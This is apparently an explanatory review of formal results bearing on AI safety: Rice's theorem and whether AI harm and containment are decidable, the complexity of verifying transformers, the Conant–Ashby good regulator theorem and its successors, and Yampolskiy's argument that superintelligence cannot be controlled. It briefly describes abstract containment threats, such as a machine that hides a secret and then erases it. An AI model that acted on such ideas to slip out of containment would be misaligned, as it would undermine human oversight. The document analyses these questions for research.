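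Agarwal presents this shortfall as the gap that the second theorem predicts, but there are simpler explanations. Range analysis is imprecise, and an exact solver could probably handle a network this small. The network was also right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere in the square, in which case it should not have been certified.

### The cost of verifying transformers

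*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a given transformer accepts any input. If "accept" means "output X", the question is whether the transformer can ever output X. The paper shows that this is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study. It becomes decidable if the transformer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, but in some settings it is still at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

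An undecidable question can arise even about a network that always halts. The input can be of any length, so it can contain the record of an arbitrarily long computation, which the network only has to check.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, used such records to prove that determining whether a simple kind of transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete. In this kind of transformer, each position takes information only from the position with the highest attention score. An algorithm can always find the answer with memory exponential in the transformer's size, but in the worst case no algorithm can use substantially less.

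Their proof represents a computation as a puzzle of tiles with matching edges. Without the tiles, the idea is as follows:

1. Take a computation that uses 2ⁿ cells of memory. Write out its history as a text, with one row for each step and the cells of each row numbered in binary.
2. Build a transformer that checks this text. At each cell, attention finds the cell just before it, so the transformer can check that the numbering is right and that the neighbours fit together.
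3. Attention also finds the latest earlier cell with the same number, which is the cell directly above in the previous row. The transformer can therefore check that each row follows from the one before.
4. The transformer accepts the text if every check succeeds and the last row shows that the computation has succeeded. It accepts some text exactly when the computation does succeed.

The transformer can be small even when the memory it checks is enormous, because the cell numbers have only n digits. The shortest text it accepts can be at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols long, or about 10³⁰⁸ symbols when n = 10.

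No context window could hold such a text. For a model that reads at most L tokens, the question is whether any text of up to L tokens leads to X. This question is in NP as long as L is not vastly larger than the model, because anyone can check a suggested text by running the model on it. The EXPSPACE result therefore depends on unlimited input length, much as Rice's theorem depends on unlimited memory.

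Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that determining whether two transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard. A developer might want to check this after compressing a model. Tools for verifying simpler networks compete in an annual contest, but Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers "remain largely out of reach". They suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot handle such large counters and might therefore be easier to verify.

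None of these results is a case of Rice's theorem, apart from the part of Agarwal's semantic barrier that cites it. They differ in which systems they cover and what they rule out:

| Result | Systems covered | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | All programs, with unlimited memory | Any algorithm that is always right |
| NP-hardness of network verification | ReLU networks of any size | A fast algorithm that is always right, if P ≠ NP |
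| Agarwal's statistical barrier | Systems that a verifier can only test | Approving every aligned system and no misaligned one |
| Sälzer and colleagues | Some transformers with fixed-width numbers | A fast algorithm that is always right |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | Transformers with simplified attention and inputs of any length | An always-right algorithm that needs much less than exponential memory |

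### Harm and the function computed

Rice's theorem also requires the property to depend only on the function a program computes. Harm often depends on other things as well. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise an interaction between proteins. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, so the same output could now be used to develop a weapon as well as a medicine.

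Alfonseca and colleagues allow for this by making the state of the world part of the program's input. That works only for facts someone has included, and nobody could have included a pathogen that was still unknown.

Rice's theorem still applies, because for any one state of the world, the functions whose outputs would do harm form a definite set, and the theorem covers that set unless it is trivial. A perfect verifier would have to solve an undecidable problem and also know every relevant fact about the world. Engineers can avoid the need to know those facts by fixing a standard in advance, such as "never outputs X", but the standard may not match the harm they want to prevent.

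### Fox's machine traits

Fox argues that intelligence, morality and containment depend partly on how a machine computes. He calls any set of Turing machines a trait, and classes traits as semantic or syntactic, as defined earlier. Combining semantic traits with "and" and "or" gives another semantic trait, so by Rice's theorem, adding more purely behavioural requirements still gives an undecidable trait unless the combination is trivial.

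Fox thinks that people's real demands also involve speed. He suggests that if ChatGPT had taken a year over each reply, the delay would plausibly have affected how intelligent people thought it was, even if the replies were impressive. He also imagines a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren towards a cliff, with less than a second to choose between going over and hitting someone. He argues that a machine that nearly always takes too long to decide in such cases is not moral, however good its eventual answers are.

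He conjectures that intelligence, superintelligence and morality are "time-bounded", meaning that every machine with the trait finishes within a computable time limit that depends on the length of the input. No non-trivial trait of this kind is semantic, because a programmer can slow any machine down without changing its answers.

For containment, Fox gives a different reason. A machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it and then output something harmless, but anyone watching the tape could read the secret. He grants that Alfonseca and colleagues would be right about containment if only the output counted. He thinks what the machine does while running counts too, so he concludes that Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable, and that the question is still open.

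Fox also proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable. He divides the machines that have a trait into two parts. A machine is in the semantic part if every machine that computes the same function also has the trait, and otherwise it is in the syntactic part. The trait is undecidable if neither part is empty and the syntactic part is finite. A computer can check whether a machine is on a finite list, so a verifier for the whole trait could be turned into a verifier for the semantic part by excluding the machines in the syntactic part. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier for the semantic part, so there can't be one for the whole trait.

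These conditions are very narrow. One trait that meets them is "never outputs X, or is this one particular machine", where that machine does output X. No time-bounded trait can meet them, because every function has programs slower than any given limit, so the semantic part is empty. Fox suggests that his theorem might one day show morality to be undecidable, but it cannot if morality is time-bounded, as he conjectures. Containment as he defines it fails the other condition. Its syntactic part is infinite, because adding an unused state to a contained machine gives another contained machine.

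A trait that Rice's theorem does not cover can still be proved undecidable. One example is "always answers within the time limit and never outputs X", which is syntactic by Fox's own argument. The proof uses Rice's construction for always-halting programs, which runs a program p on an input x for a limited number of steps and outputs X only if p has halted by then. The number of steps must grow with the length of the constructed program's own input, and the time limit must be long enough to run them. The constructed program then always meets the limit and has the trait exactly when p never halts on x, so the trait is undecidable.

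A similar argument applies to containment. A program built like HaltHarm could run p on x and then reveal a secret. It is contained exactly when p never halts on x, provided running p does not itself count as a leak. If it did, hardly any program that does open-ended work would be contained.

Fox's framework therefore helps show when someone has misapplied Rice's theorem, as Alfonseca and colleagues did with superintelligence. It is less useful for determining whether a trait is decidable, because the constructions above work for both semantic and syntactic traits.

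Fox advises anyone who wants to verify machines to include at least one demand that is not purely behavioural. The time-limit example shows that this is not enough. Such a demand helps when a checker can decide whether a program meets it and meeting it guarantees the behaviour people want, as with the earlier requirement that every program end with a routine that replaces X with "ok".

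## What the Conant–Ashby theorem says and how it is proved

Unlike Rice's theorem, which is about judging programs, the Conant–Ashby theorem is about acting on a system to keep its outcomes steady. In 1970 engineers were building models of the air traffic around New York and the hormones of pregnant sheep, hoping the models would help them control these systems. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby set out to prove that a model is necessary.

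### States, actions and outcomes

The proof concerns a single act of regulation. The system is in some state s, the regulator takes some action r, and a rule ψ determines the outcome z = ψ(r, s). S, R and Z are the sets of possible states, actions and outcomes. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. The state describes the bird and the gun, the action is what happens in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

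Each state s has a probability p(s), which the regulator cannot change. The regulator may choose its actions at random, so its behaviour consists of the probabilities p(r | s) of taking action r in state s. If it never chooses at random, its action is a function of the state.

For example, suppose a system has three equally likely states, and a regulator has three possible actions, a, b and c. The table gives the outcome of each action in each state.

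| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | y | y |
| b | y | x | z |
| c | x | y | x |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The policy (a, b, c) takes action a in state 1, b in state 2 and c in state 3.

### Entropy

Conant and Ashby consider three ways to measure a regulator's success. The first is whether the outcome always falls within a chosen set of good outcomes. The second, for numerical outcomes, is whether their root mean square is small enough. The third, which they adopt, is whether the outcomes have low entropy, a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. Entropy has the advantage of also applying to outcomes people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

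The entropy of the outcomes, in bits, is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over every outcome z that has some chance of occurring. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. Two equally likely outcomes, such as the results of a fair coin toss, have an entropy of 1 bit, and three equally likely outcomes have log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

A regulator is optimal if no other regulator of the same system achieves lower entropy. An optimal regulator can still do badly. If every action had the same effect, every regulator would be optimal, however widely the outcomes varied.

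In the example, some policies do much better than others:

| Policy | Outcomes in states 1, 2 and 3 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (a, a, a) | x, y, y | 0.918 |
| (b, b, b) | y, x, z | 1.585 |
| (c, c, c) | x, y, x | 0.918 |
| (a, b, c) | x, x, x | 0 |
| (c, b, c) | x, x, x | 0 |
| (b, a, a) | y, y, y | 0 |

The figure of 0.918 comes from one outcome with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. No constant action gives a lower figure, and neither does choosing at random without looking at the state. The regulator has to respond to the state to reach zero.

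### The theorem and its proof

> Among the regulators that minimise H(Z), the simplest choose their action as a function of the system's state.

"Simplest" here means having no unnecessary randomness. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes this precise with H(R | S), the average uncertainty about the regulator's action once the state is known. This entropy is zero exactly when the action is a function of the state.

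The main step in the proof is the lemma that if an optimal regulator might take any of several actions in the same state, all of those actions lead to the same outcome. States that never occur don't affect H(Z), so the proof doesn't need to cover them.

1. Suppose the lemma is false. Then there is an optimal regulator that, in some state s, sometimes takes an action r₁ that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes an action r₂ that leads to a different outcome z₂.
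2. Label the outcomes so that z₁ is at least as probable overall as z₂.
3. Change the regulator so that, in state s, it takes r₁ slightly more often and r₂ less often by the same amount. The probability of z₁ rises by some small amount Δ, and the probability of z₂ falls by Δ. Nothing else changes.
4. This lowers the entropy. As Δ grows from zero, H(Z) changes at the rate log₂ [(p(z₂) − Δ) / (p(z₁) + Δ)]. The fraction is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative.
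5. But the original regulator was optimal, so no change could have lowered the entropy. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

For example, suppose a regulator follows (a, b, c) but tosses a coin between a and b whenever the system is in state 1. The outcome is x with probability 5/6 and y with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.650 bits. Since x is already more likely, the regulator can lower the entropy by choosing a more often in state 1. The entropy reaches zero when the regulator always chooses a in that state.

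The theorem follows from the lemma. Given any optimal regulator, we can pick, for each state, one of the actions it might take there and make it always take that one. By the lemma, this does not change the outcome in any state, so the regulator is still optimal, and its action is now a function of the state.

To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal regulators produce the same probability distribution over outcomes. This assumption fails in the example, where (a, b, c) always produces x and (b, a, a) always produces y. The theorem still holds, because the argument above starts from a single optimal regulator and involves no comparison with another.

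The theorem makes it easier to search for a good regulator because, as Conant and Ashby point out, a designer needs to consider only functions from states to actions. The example has 27 such functions, compared with infinitely many ways of choosing actions at random. Four of the functions reach zero entropy. Two always produce x, namely (a, b, c) and (c, b, c), and two always produce y, namely (b, a, a) and (b, c, a).

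### The claim about every good regulator

The 1970 paper has more than a thousand citations, many of them for the claim in its title. Thobani gives examples from psychology and robotics. Writers in psychology cite the theorem as proof that the brain must build and use a model of its environment, and a robotics paper of advice for new graduate students cites it to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. The 1970 paper also appears in the Santa Fe Institute's collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. Crutchfield's commentary there, *Requisite Complexity*, connects it with later advances in information theory and presents today's research on complex systems as a revival of cybernetics.

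The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck trying to read Conant and Ashby's paper, because it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. He instead stated his own guess at the theorem's core. The proof is sound if there are finitely many states and actions, but it establishes less than the title claims.

The theorem covers only some good regulators, although the paper's title refers to all of them. In the example, a regulator could follow (a, b, c) except in state 1, where it tosses a coin to choose between a and c. Both actions produce x in that state, so the outcome's entropy is still zero and the regulator is optimal. But its action is not a function of the state, so it is not a "model" in the theorem's sense.

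Directly after the proof, Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but they call all of these "unnecessarily complex". Virgo and colleagues object to the paper's title because of these exceptions. The title overstates the theorem, which shows only that a regulator gains nothing by choosing at random if it can see the system's state.

Thobani also questions whether a regulator without randomness is always simpler to build. A cheap valve might wobble between two settings that work equally well, and a valve that stayed at one setting might need more careful engineering. The cheap valve would then be simpler to make but more complex by the theorem's standard.

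### Perfect knowledge of the state

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof relies on the regulator knowing the state exactly. Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that receives information about the disturbances affecting a system. But in the proof they let it choose the probabilities of its responses separately for each state, which it can do only if it can distinguish all the states.

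Without this assumption, the conclusion can be false. Suppose the regulator in the example relies on a sensor that reports the correct state 90% of the time and each of the other two states 5% of the time. If it applies the policy (c, b, c) to the sensor's reports, it produces x about 93% of the time, and the entropy is about 0.41 bits. Any regulator that ignores the reports leaves at least 0.918 bits of entropy, so the best regulator must use them. Its action in a given state then depends on whether the sensor is wrong, so the action is not a function of the state. Later versions of the theorem allow for imperfect information.

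Conant and Ashby distinguish two kinds of regulation by the information the regulator receives, using a cow as an example. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is "error-controlled" regulation, because it begins only after the temperature has fallen. But if cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body responds before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call this "cause-controlled" and consider it more advanced, because it can in principle prevent all variation, whereas error control always leaves some. They mainly have cause-controlled regulation in mind, although they say that the theorem applies to both kinds.

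An ordinary thermostat can keep a room comfortable without meeting the theorem's conditions. It measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome it is supposed to regulate, and has no information about the weather or an open window. Treating the present temperature as the state and the temperature a minute later as the outcome does not make it fit the proof, which requires the state and the thermostat's action to determine the outcome, because the open window also affects the later temperature. If the state includes the window, the thermostat no longer measures the whole state.

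### What counts as a model

Conant and Ashby found the word "model" hard to define. Their first example, a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, has the same proportions as the original, but a relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the height of the mountains, and a subway map may show correctly only which stations are connected. They found no natural boundary between models and other things, and remarked that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true, including the one in their title. They settled on calling a regulator a model of a system if its actions are a function of the system's states.

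This is much weaker than the claim in their abstract that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system. An isomorphism matches two things one to one. In the example, the policy (a, b, c) is one to one, so anyone who sees the action can work out the state. The policy (c, b, c) is not one to one, because it takes action c in both state 1 and state 3, and anyone who sees c can't tell which of the two occurred. Both policies are optimal and free of randomness, so under the theorem they are equally good models.

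In their comments after the proof, Conant and Ashby write "homo- or isomorphism" instead. A homomorphism may merge several states into one, and Virgo and colleagues describe this kind of model as a coarse-grained version of the system. Normally, a homomorphism must also preserve some structure, such as which state follows which. But in the proof, the states and actions are plain lists with no structure to preserve, so any function from one to the other is a homomorphism.

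A function can even map every state to the same action. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The hole's location is the state, and the putter's angle is the action. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator with no randomness. It counts as a model of the hole's location because a constant is still a function of that location, but the angle carries no information about where the hole is. Wentworth gives a case at the opposite extreme, a regulator that only copies the state it receives to its output. This also counts as a model, however complex the system is.

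In *Good Regulator Theorem*, Erdogan (2021) compares the theorem with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Researchers in that field distinguish a policy, which gives the action to take in each state, from a model, which predicts what each possible action would lead to. Conant and Ashby use the word "model" for what these researchers call a policy. In the example, the table of outcomes is a model in the reinforcement learning sense because it shows what every action would do in every state. The policy (c, b, c) gives only one action for each of the three states, so it doesn't show what action a would do in state 3.

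Someone designing this policy may well need the table of outcomes. Conant and Ashby argue that successful regulation implies that somebody has built a model, either deliberately or in the course of improving the regulator. But their theorem is about the finished regulator, not how it was made. A designer could find (c, b, c) without writing down the table, by trying policies one after another and keeping the one with the steadiest outcomes. Erdogan notes that by the theorem's definition, even "model-free" reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without learning to predict its effects, is model-based.

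Wentworth argues that if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them, the claim in the title is "simply false". He accepts a more modest claim, that a simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then used it to choose an action. A regulator can behave this way without actually working out the state.

This also weakens Conant and Ashby's conclusion that, if the brain meets the theorem's conditions, there can no longer be any question whether it models its environment. The theorem would show only that such a brain responds to each state of its environment in a fixed way. Virgo and colleagues report that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. These systems seem to conflict with the claim in the paper's title, but they are consistent with the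 theorem, which counts any fixed set of responses as a model.

### Low entropy and good outcomes

Entropy depends only on how predictable the outcomes are, not on whether anybody wants them. In the example, (b, a, a) always produces y, so it scores as well as (a, b, c), which always produces x. If x were a safe landing and y a crash, a regulator that made every aircraft crash would count as optimal under the theorem. Erdogan makes the same point with an agent that always closes its eyes and so always ends up in the same state. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tried to clean them would sometimes fail, so the outcome would vary. One that did nothing would always get streets full of garbage, so its outcomes would have lower entropy.

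Entropy also does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If a room is equally likely to be at 20 or 21 degrees, its temperature has an entropy of 1 bit, and the entropy is the same if the two possible temperatures are 20 and 90 degrees.

Another participant in the discussion defended Conant and Ashby by arguing that a "good regulator" is good at keeping outcomes regular, not one that produces good outcomes. Conant and Ashby state plainly that they define success as minimal entropy, and they never claim that this matches what people value. But they introduce regulation with examples such as hitting a pheasant, in which one outcome is clearly the goal, and define success as minimal entropy only later. A reader who remembers the examples and the title could easily miss the change.

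Thobani reports a more charitable reading from a reviewer: Conant and Ashby may have thought that the hard part of regulation is keeping outcomes within a narrow range, and that one can choose where the range lies. This reading fits the example in which a designer who knows how to produce a constant outcome can choose between x and y, but not the garbage example, where one outcome is much easier to keep constant than the other.

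Some defenders argue that the choice of entropy matters little, because one can restate a problem about good outcomes as a problem about entropy. They attach random coin tosses to each outcome, with more tosses for worse outcomes, so that bad outcomes add entropy. A participant who proposed this conceded that the 1970 proof does not cover it. The proof requires the state and the action to determine the outcome completely, and they would not do so once coin tosses were added.

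A simpler remedy is to choose a goal and measure success by the probability of reaching it. The theorem still holds, as Erdogan expects. For each state, the regulator can fix one action that reaches the goal, or any action if none does. Its action is then a function of the state, and no regulator has a higher chance of success. If the goal in the example is y, the simplest optimal regulators are (b, a, a) and (b, c, a), and the two that always produce x are now the worst possible.

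## Later versions of the Conant–Ashby theorem

Several later results come closer than the 1970 paper to proving its title's claim that successful regulation requires a model. They make different assumptions about the regulator and define "model" differently. In AI research, "world model" is itself "surprisingly ambiguous", according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), because researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators and predictors of what an action will do. Some papers repeat the original claim without repairing the proof. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) describe good regulation as a one-to-one mapping between regulator and system, which Conant and Ashby did not establish.

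### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published the internal model principle, which concerns controllers that remove an error completely and keep doing so when parts of the system change slightly.

For example, suppose a car on cruise control starts up a long, even slope and needs 10 extra units of throttle to hold its speed. If the controller adds 5 units for each km/h the car falls below its set speed, the car settles about 2 km/h too slow, because the extra throttle would vanish if the error did. A stronger response shrinks the error but never removes it. Engineers therefore add an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors and sets the throttle from that total. Once the error reaches zero, the total stops changing and the throttle stays where the slope requires it.

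The slope is a constant disturbance, and the controller's integrator stays constant when there is no error. In this limited sense, the integrator models the disturbance. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same frequency.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version for any system with finitely many states. The system has three parts: a controller, the plant that it controls, and an outside world that affects both and that neither can affect. The theorem has four hypotheses:

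- **Stability.** Wherever the system starts, it ends up in a set of states in which the state of the outside world determines everything else.
- **Perfect regulation.** The error is zero in all of these states.
- **Error feedback.** While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- **Detectability.** Anyone who knew the sequence of controller states could work out the state of the outside world.

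Therefore, once the error is gone, each state of the outside world has its own controller state, and the controller moves through these states in step with the world.

For example, a greenhouse might have daylight that cycles through 0, 1 and 2 units, and a lamp that has to keep the total at 2. The lamp controller's only input is a light meter inside the greenhouse. When regulation is perfect, the meter always reads 2, so it gives no information about the time of day. The controller still has to turn the lamp from 2 units to 1 to 0 at the right moments, so it needs something like a clock with three positions.

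The match must be one to one. If two states of the outside world went with the same controller state, then by error feedback the controller's next state would also be the same in both cases, and so would every later one. Nobody could then use the sequence of controller states to tell the two outside states apart, which contradicts detectability.

The result depends heavily on the error-feedback hypothesis. If the greenhouse had a second meter outdoors, the controller could subtract the outdoor reading from 2 and would need no clock. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this hypothesis the hardest to motivate. Detectability is easier to defend, because one can always merge outside states that never affect the controller.

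Wonham's second version derives error feedback instead of assuming it. It requires regulation to stay perfect under a wide range of changes to the system's parts. If the greenhouse lamp grew dimmer with age, for example, subtracting the outdoor reading from 2 would leave the plants with too little light, and the controller could detect this only from the indoor meter.

The principle applies only to perfect regulation. A cruise control that stays within 2 km/h of the set speed is good enough for most drivers and needs no integrator.

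Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, give a general definition of this kind of model. For systems without inputs, M models X if a map from the states of X to those of M meets two conditions. Every state of M must correspond to some state of X, and applying the map after X takes one step must give the same result as applying it first and then letting M take one step. This definition is stricter than Conant and Ashby's, which has no condition on how states change. For example, a three-position clock that never moves does not model the daylight. But an object with only one state still models everything, and Baltieri and colleagues accept that their definition admits trivial cases.

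### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues, the same four researchers as Baltieri and colleagues, drop the principle's special hypotheses in this later paper. Their regulator is a deterministic machine. At each step it takes an action that depends on its state, receives a sensor reading from the environment, and moves to a new state. An observer decides which combined states of machine and environment are acceptable. The machine is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of acceptable combined states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

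Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The temperature must stay between 19 and 25 degrees. A thermostat turns the heater off at 24 degrees and on at 20. If the system starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, the heater will always be either on at 20 to 23 degrees or off at 21 to 24. These states form R.

An observer can use R to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. While the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is between 20 and 23 degrees, and while it is off, between 21 and 24. The beliefs must change consistently, so a new belief has to include every temperature that both the old belief and the latest reading allow, but it may include others. If the heater is on and the thermostat reads 22, a careful reasoner would conclude that the temperature is exactly 22, but the definition allows the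 new belief to be "between 20 and 23" again. Every temperature that the thermostat believes possible is also acceptable.

Virgo and colleagues prove that a machine is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it in this way. The theorem has no exceptions for "unnecessarily complex" regulators, and it covers self-regulation, such as an animal keeping itself warm. The proof is easy because the beliefs contain the same information as R in a different form.

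Because this definition is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, but it still counts as having a model. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective whose beliefs change with each new clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always begin by making a model. They also stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, since a different choice of R gives the same machine different beliefs.

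### Memory for tasks not yet known

Wentworth's repaired theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* is based on the idea that a regulator needs more than a trivial model if it has to prepare for several possible tasks.

Wentworth first replaces low entropy with high expected utility, the average score of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He also lets the regulator receive an imperfect signal instead of the system's exact state. The regulator can use the signal to calculate a posterior distribution, which is the probability of each state given that signal. The same actions are optimal for any two signals with the same posterior, so the simplest optimal regulators choose their action as a function of the posterior. Wentworth was not sure whether this also holds for entropy.

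So far, the regulator only has to behave as if it had calculated the posterior. To show that it must store the posterior, Wentworth adds a delay between the signal and the decision. Suppose a traveller looks at the sky in the morning. A red or hazy sky means a 20% chance of rain, a cloudy one 40% and a black one 70%. If the only later decision is whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 50%, the traveller needs to remember only whether the sky was black. But a neighbour might also ask whether to hang out washing, which makes sense only if the chance of rain is below 30%. The traveller must then also remember whether the sky was cloudy, but not whether it was red or hazy, because both mean the same chance of rain.

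The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes the decisions with the highest expected utility.
- Information arrives in two stages, and the later information determines the task.
- The regulator stores as little as it can from the first stage without making worse decisions.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task has a different best action.

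Under these conditions, what the regulator stores matches the posterior one to one. If two signals have different posteriors, some task requires different actions for them, so the regulator must store something different for each. If they have the same posterior, no task requires the regulator to distinguish them, so a regulator with minimal memory stores the same thing for both.

This is a much richer sense of "model" than Conant and Ashby's, and the theorem sets a minimum on the regulator's memory. The third condition only rules out storing unnecessary information. Without it, the regulator would still have to store enough to tell any two posteriors apart, but it could keep a photograph of the sky and calculate nothing until the task arrived.

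One reader of the post concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which assumes optimal decisions and, for the exact match, minimal memory. The stored information also covers only the probable state of the system and need not include how the regulator's actions would change that state.

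### World models recovered from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a result about the effects of actions in an environment with finitely many states. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with a known limit on the error.

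The agent receives a goal and then chooses its actions. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem assumes that:

- the transition probabilities never change, there are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the current state and never chooses at random;
- for every goal of up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

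Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent's goal is either to press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pulls of the lever, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. The buttons do not affect the lever, so the agent should press the button for the more likely result. If k is 6, the chance of at most 6 openings is about 35%, so a perfect agent presses blue. If k is 7, the chance of at most 7 openings is about 62%, so it presses red. The switch from blue to red at k = 7 indicates that the probability is about 0.7. More pulls give a more precise estimate.

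For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.075 when n is 101 and to 0.0075 when n is 10,001. The formula is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, it permits an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times P. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may therefore meet the standard without having learned about unlikely transitions, which could include accidents.

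Their second theorem concerns agents whose goals depend only on the state immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal even though its choices give no useful bounds on any transition probability. An observer can tell from its choices which of two actions is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. The need for a world model, in this sense, comes from goals with several steps.

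*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. The extension requires δ to be less than 1/2, because an agent that chose between the red and blue buttons by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

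The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that acts at random will eventually pull the lever ten times, so it needs knowledge only to choose the first button. Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to what really happens, including events the agent cannot see. If they referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

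The goals in these proofs are close to direct tests of whether an agent has the probabilities right, and an agent might do many useful jobs well but fail such tests. Richens and colleagues reply in part that their proof uses only a small set of n goals, not every goal of that length. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

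Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They do not accept Conant and Ashby's function from states to actions as meaningful evidence of a model.

### Models inside neural networks

Another approach is to look for a model inside the agent. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, consider the 1970 theorem of little immediate use for this because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". They do not say which premises they mean, but exact knowledge of the system's state is an obvious candidate.

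In their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function turns its internal activity into a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the description might be its position on a floor plan. The network has *learned* the model only if no equally simple function can get the same description from the raw camera input. The definition covers the current state of the world, not the effects of actions.

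Li and colleagues do not assume that a system with perfect results has a model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the list of moves in a table, but they think it unhelpful to call such a table a model of the game. By contrast, a table that listed the right choice for every goal would contain a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because anyone could calculate the transition probabilities from its entries. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether an agent has a model even if they agreed on everything it does.

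| Result | What counts as a model | Where it sets a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model principle | A part of the controller that changes in step with the outside world | Removing one kind of error completely, using error feedback |
| Virgo and colleagues | Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute | Nowhere, since a doorstop qualifies |
| Wentworth | Stored information that matches the posterior | Optimal decisions in a varied set of later tasks |
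| Richens and colleagues | Transition probabilities that others can calculate from the agent's choices | Near-optimal pursuit of many goals with several steps |
| Li and colleagues | A description of the world that a simple function can extract from internal activity | Nowhere, since this is a definition to test by experiment |

Each minimum applies to the system that regulates or pursues the goals. If a capable AI agent meets the conditions set by Richens and colleagues, their theorem shows that its behaviour contains accurate information about its environment. It does not show how well people must understand the agent to oversee it. The theorem would apply to the overseers only if the AI were their environment and they had to steer it towards a wide range of multi-step goals almost as well as anyone could. The internal model principle would apply to them only if they had to keep the AI's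 behaviour exactly on target.

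## The argument that people cannot control what they cannot model

Yampolskiy collects evidence from thirteen fields that people cannot control advanced AI. The first is control theory, where he applies the Conant–Ashby theorem. He quotes Conant and Ashby's claim that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. He adds that people cannot model superintelligent systems, and says Ashby showed that such modeling "is necessary for successful control". The journal version of his paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps the conclusion that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled".

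Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. An effective regulator of a system must be a model of that system.
2. To control a superintelligence, people would have to be an effective regulator of it.
3. People cannot model a superintelligence.
4. Therefore people cannot control a superintelligence.

Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, so it does not prove line 1. The claim about every effective regulator comes from a 2018 paper by M. Ashby (not W. Ross Ashby, who proved the theorem with Conant), which Yampolskiy also quotes. The quoted passage includes the qualification that "being effective does not require being optimal".

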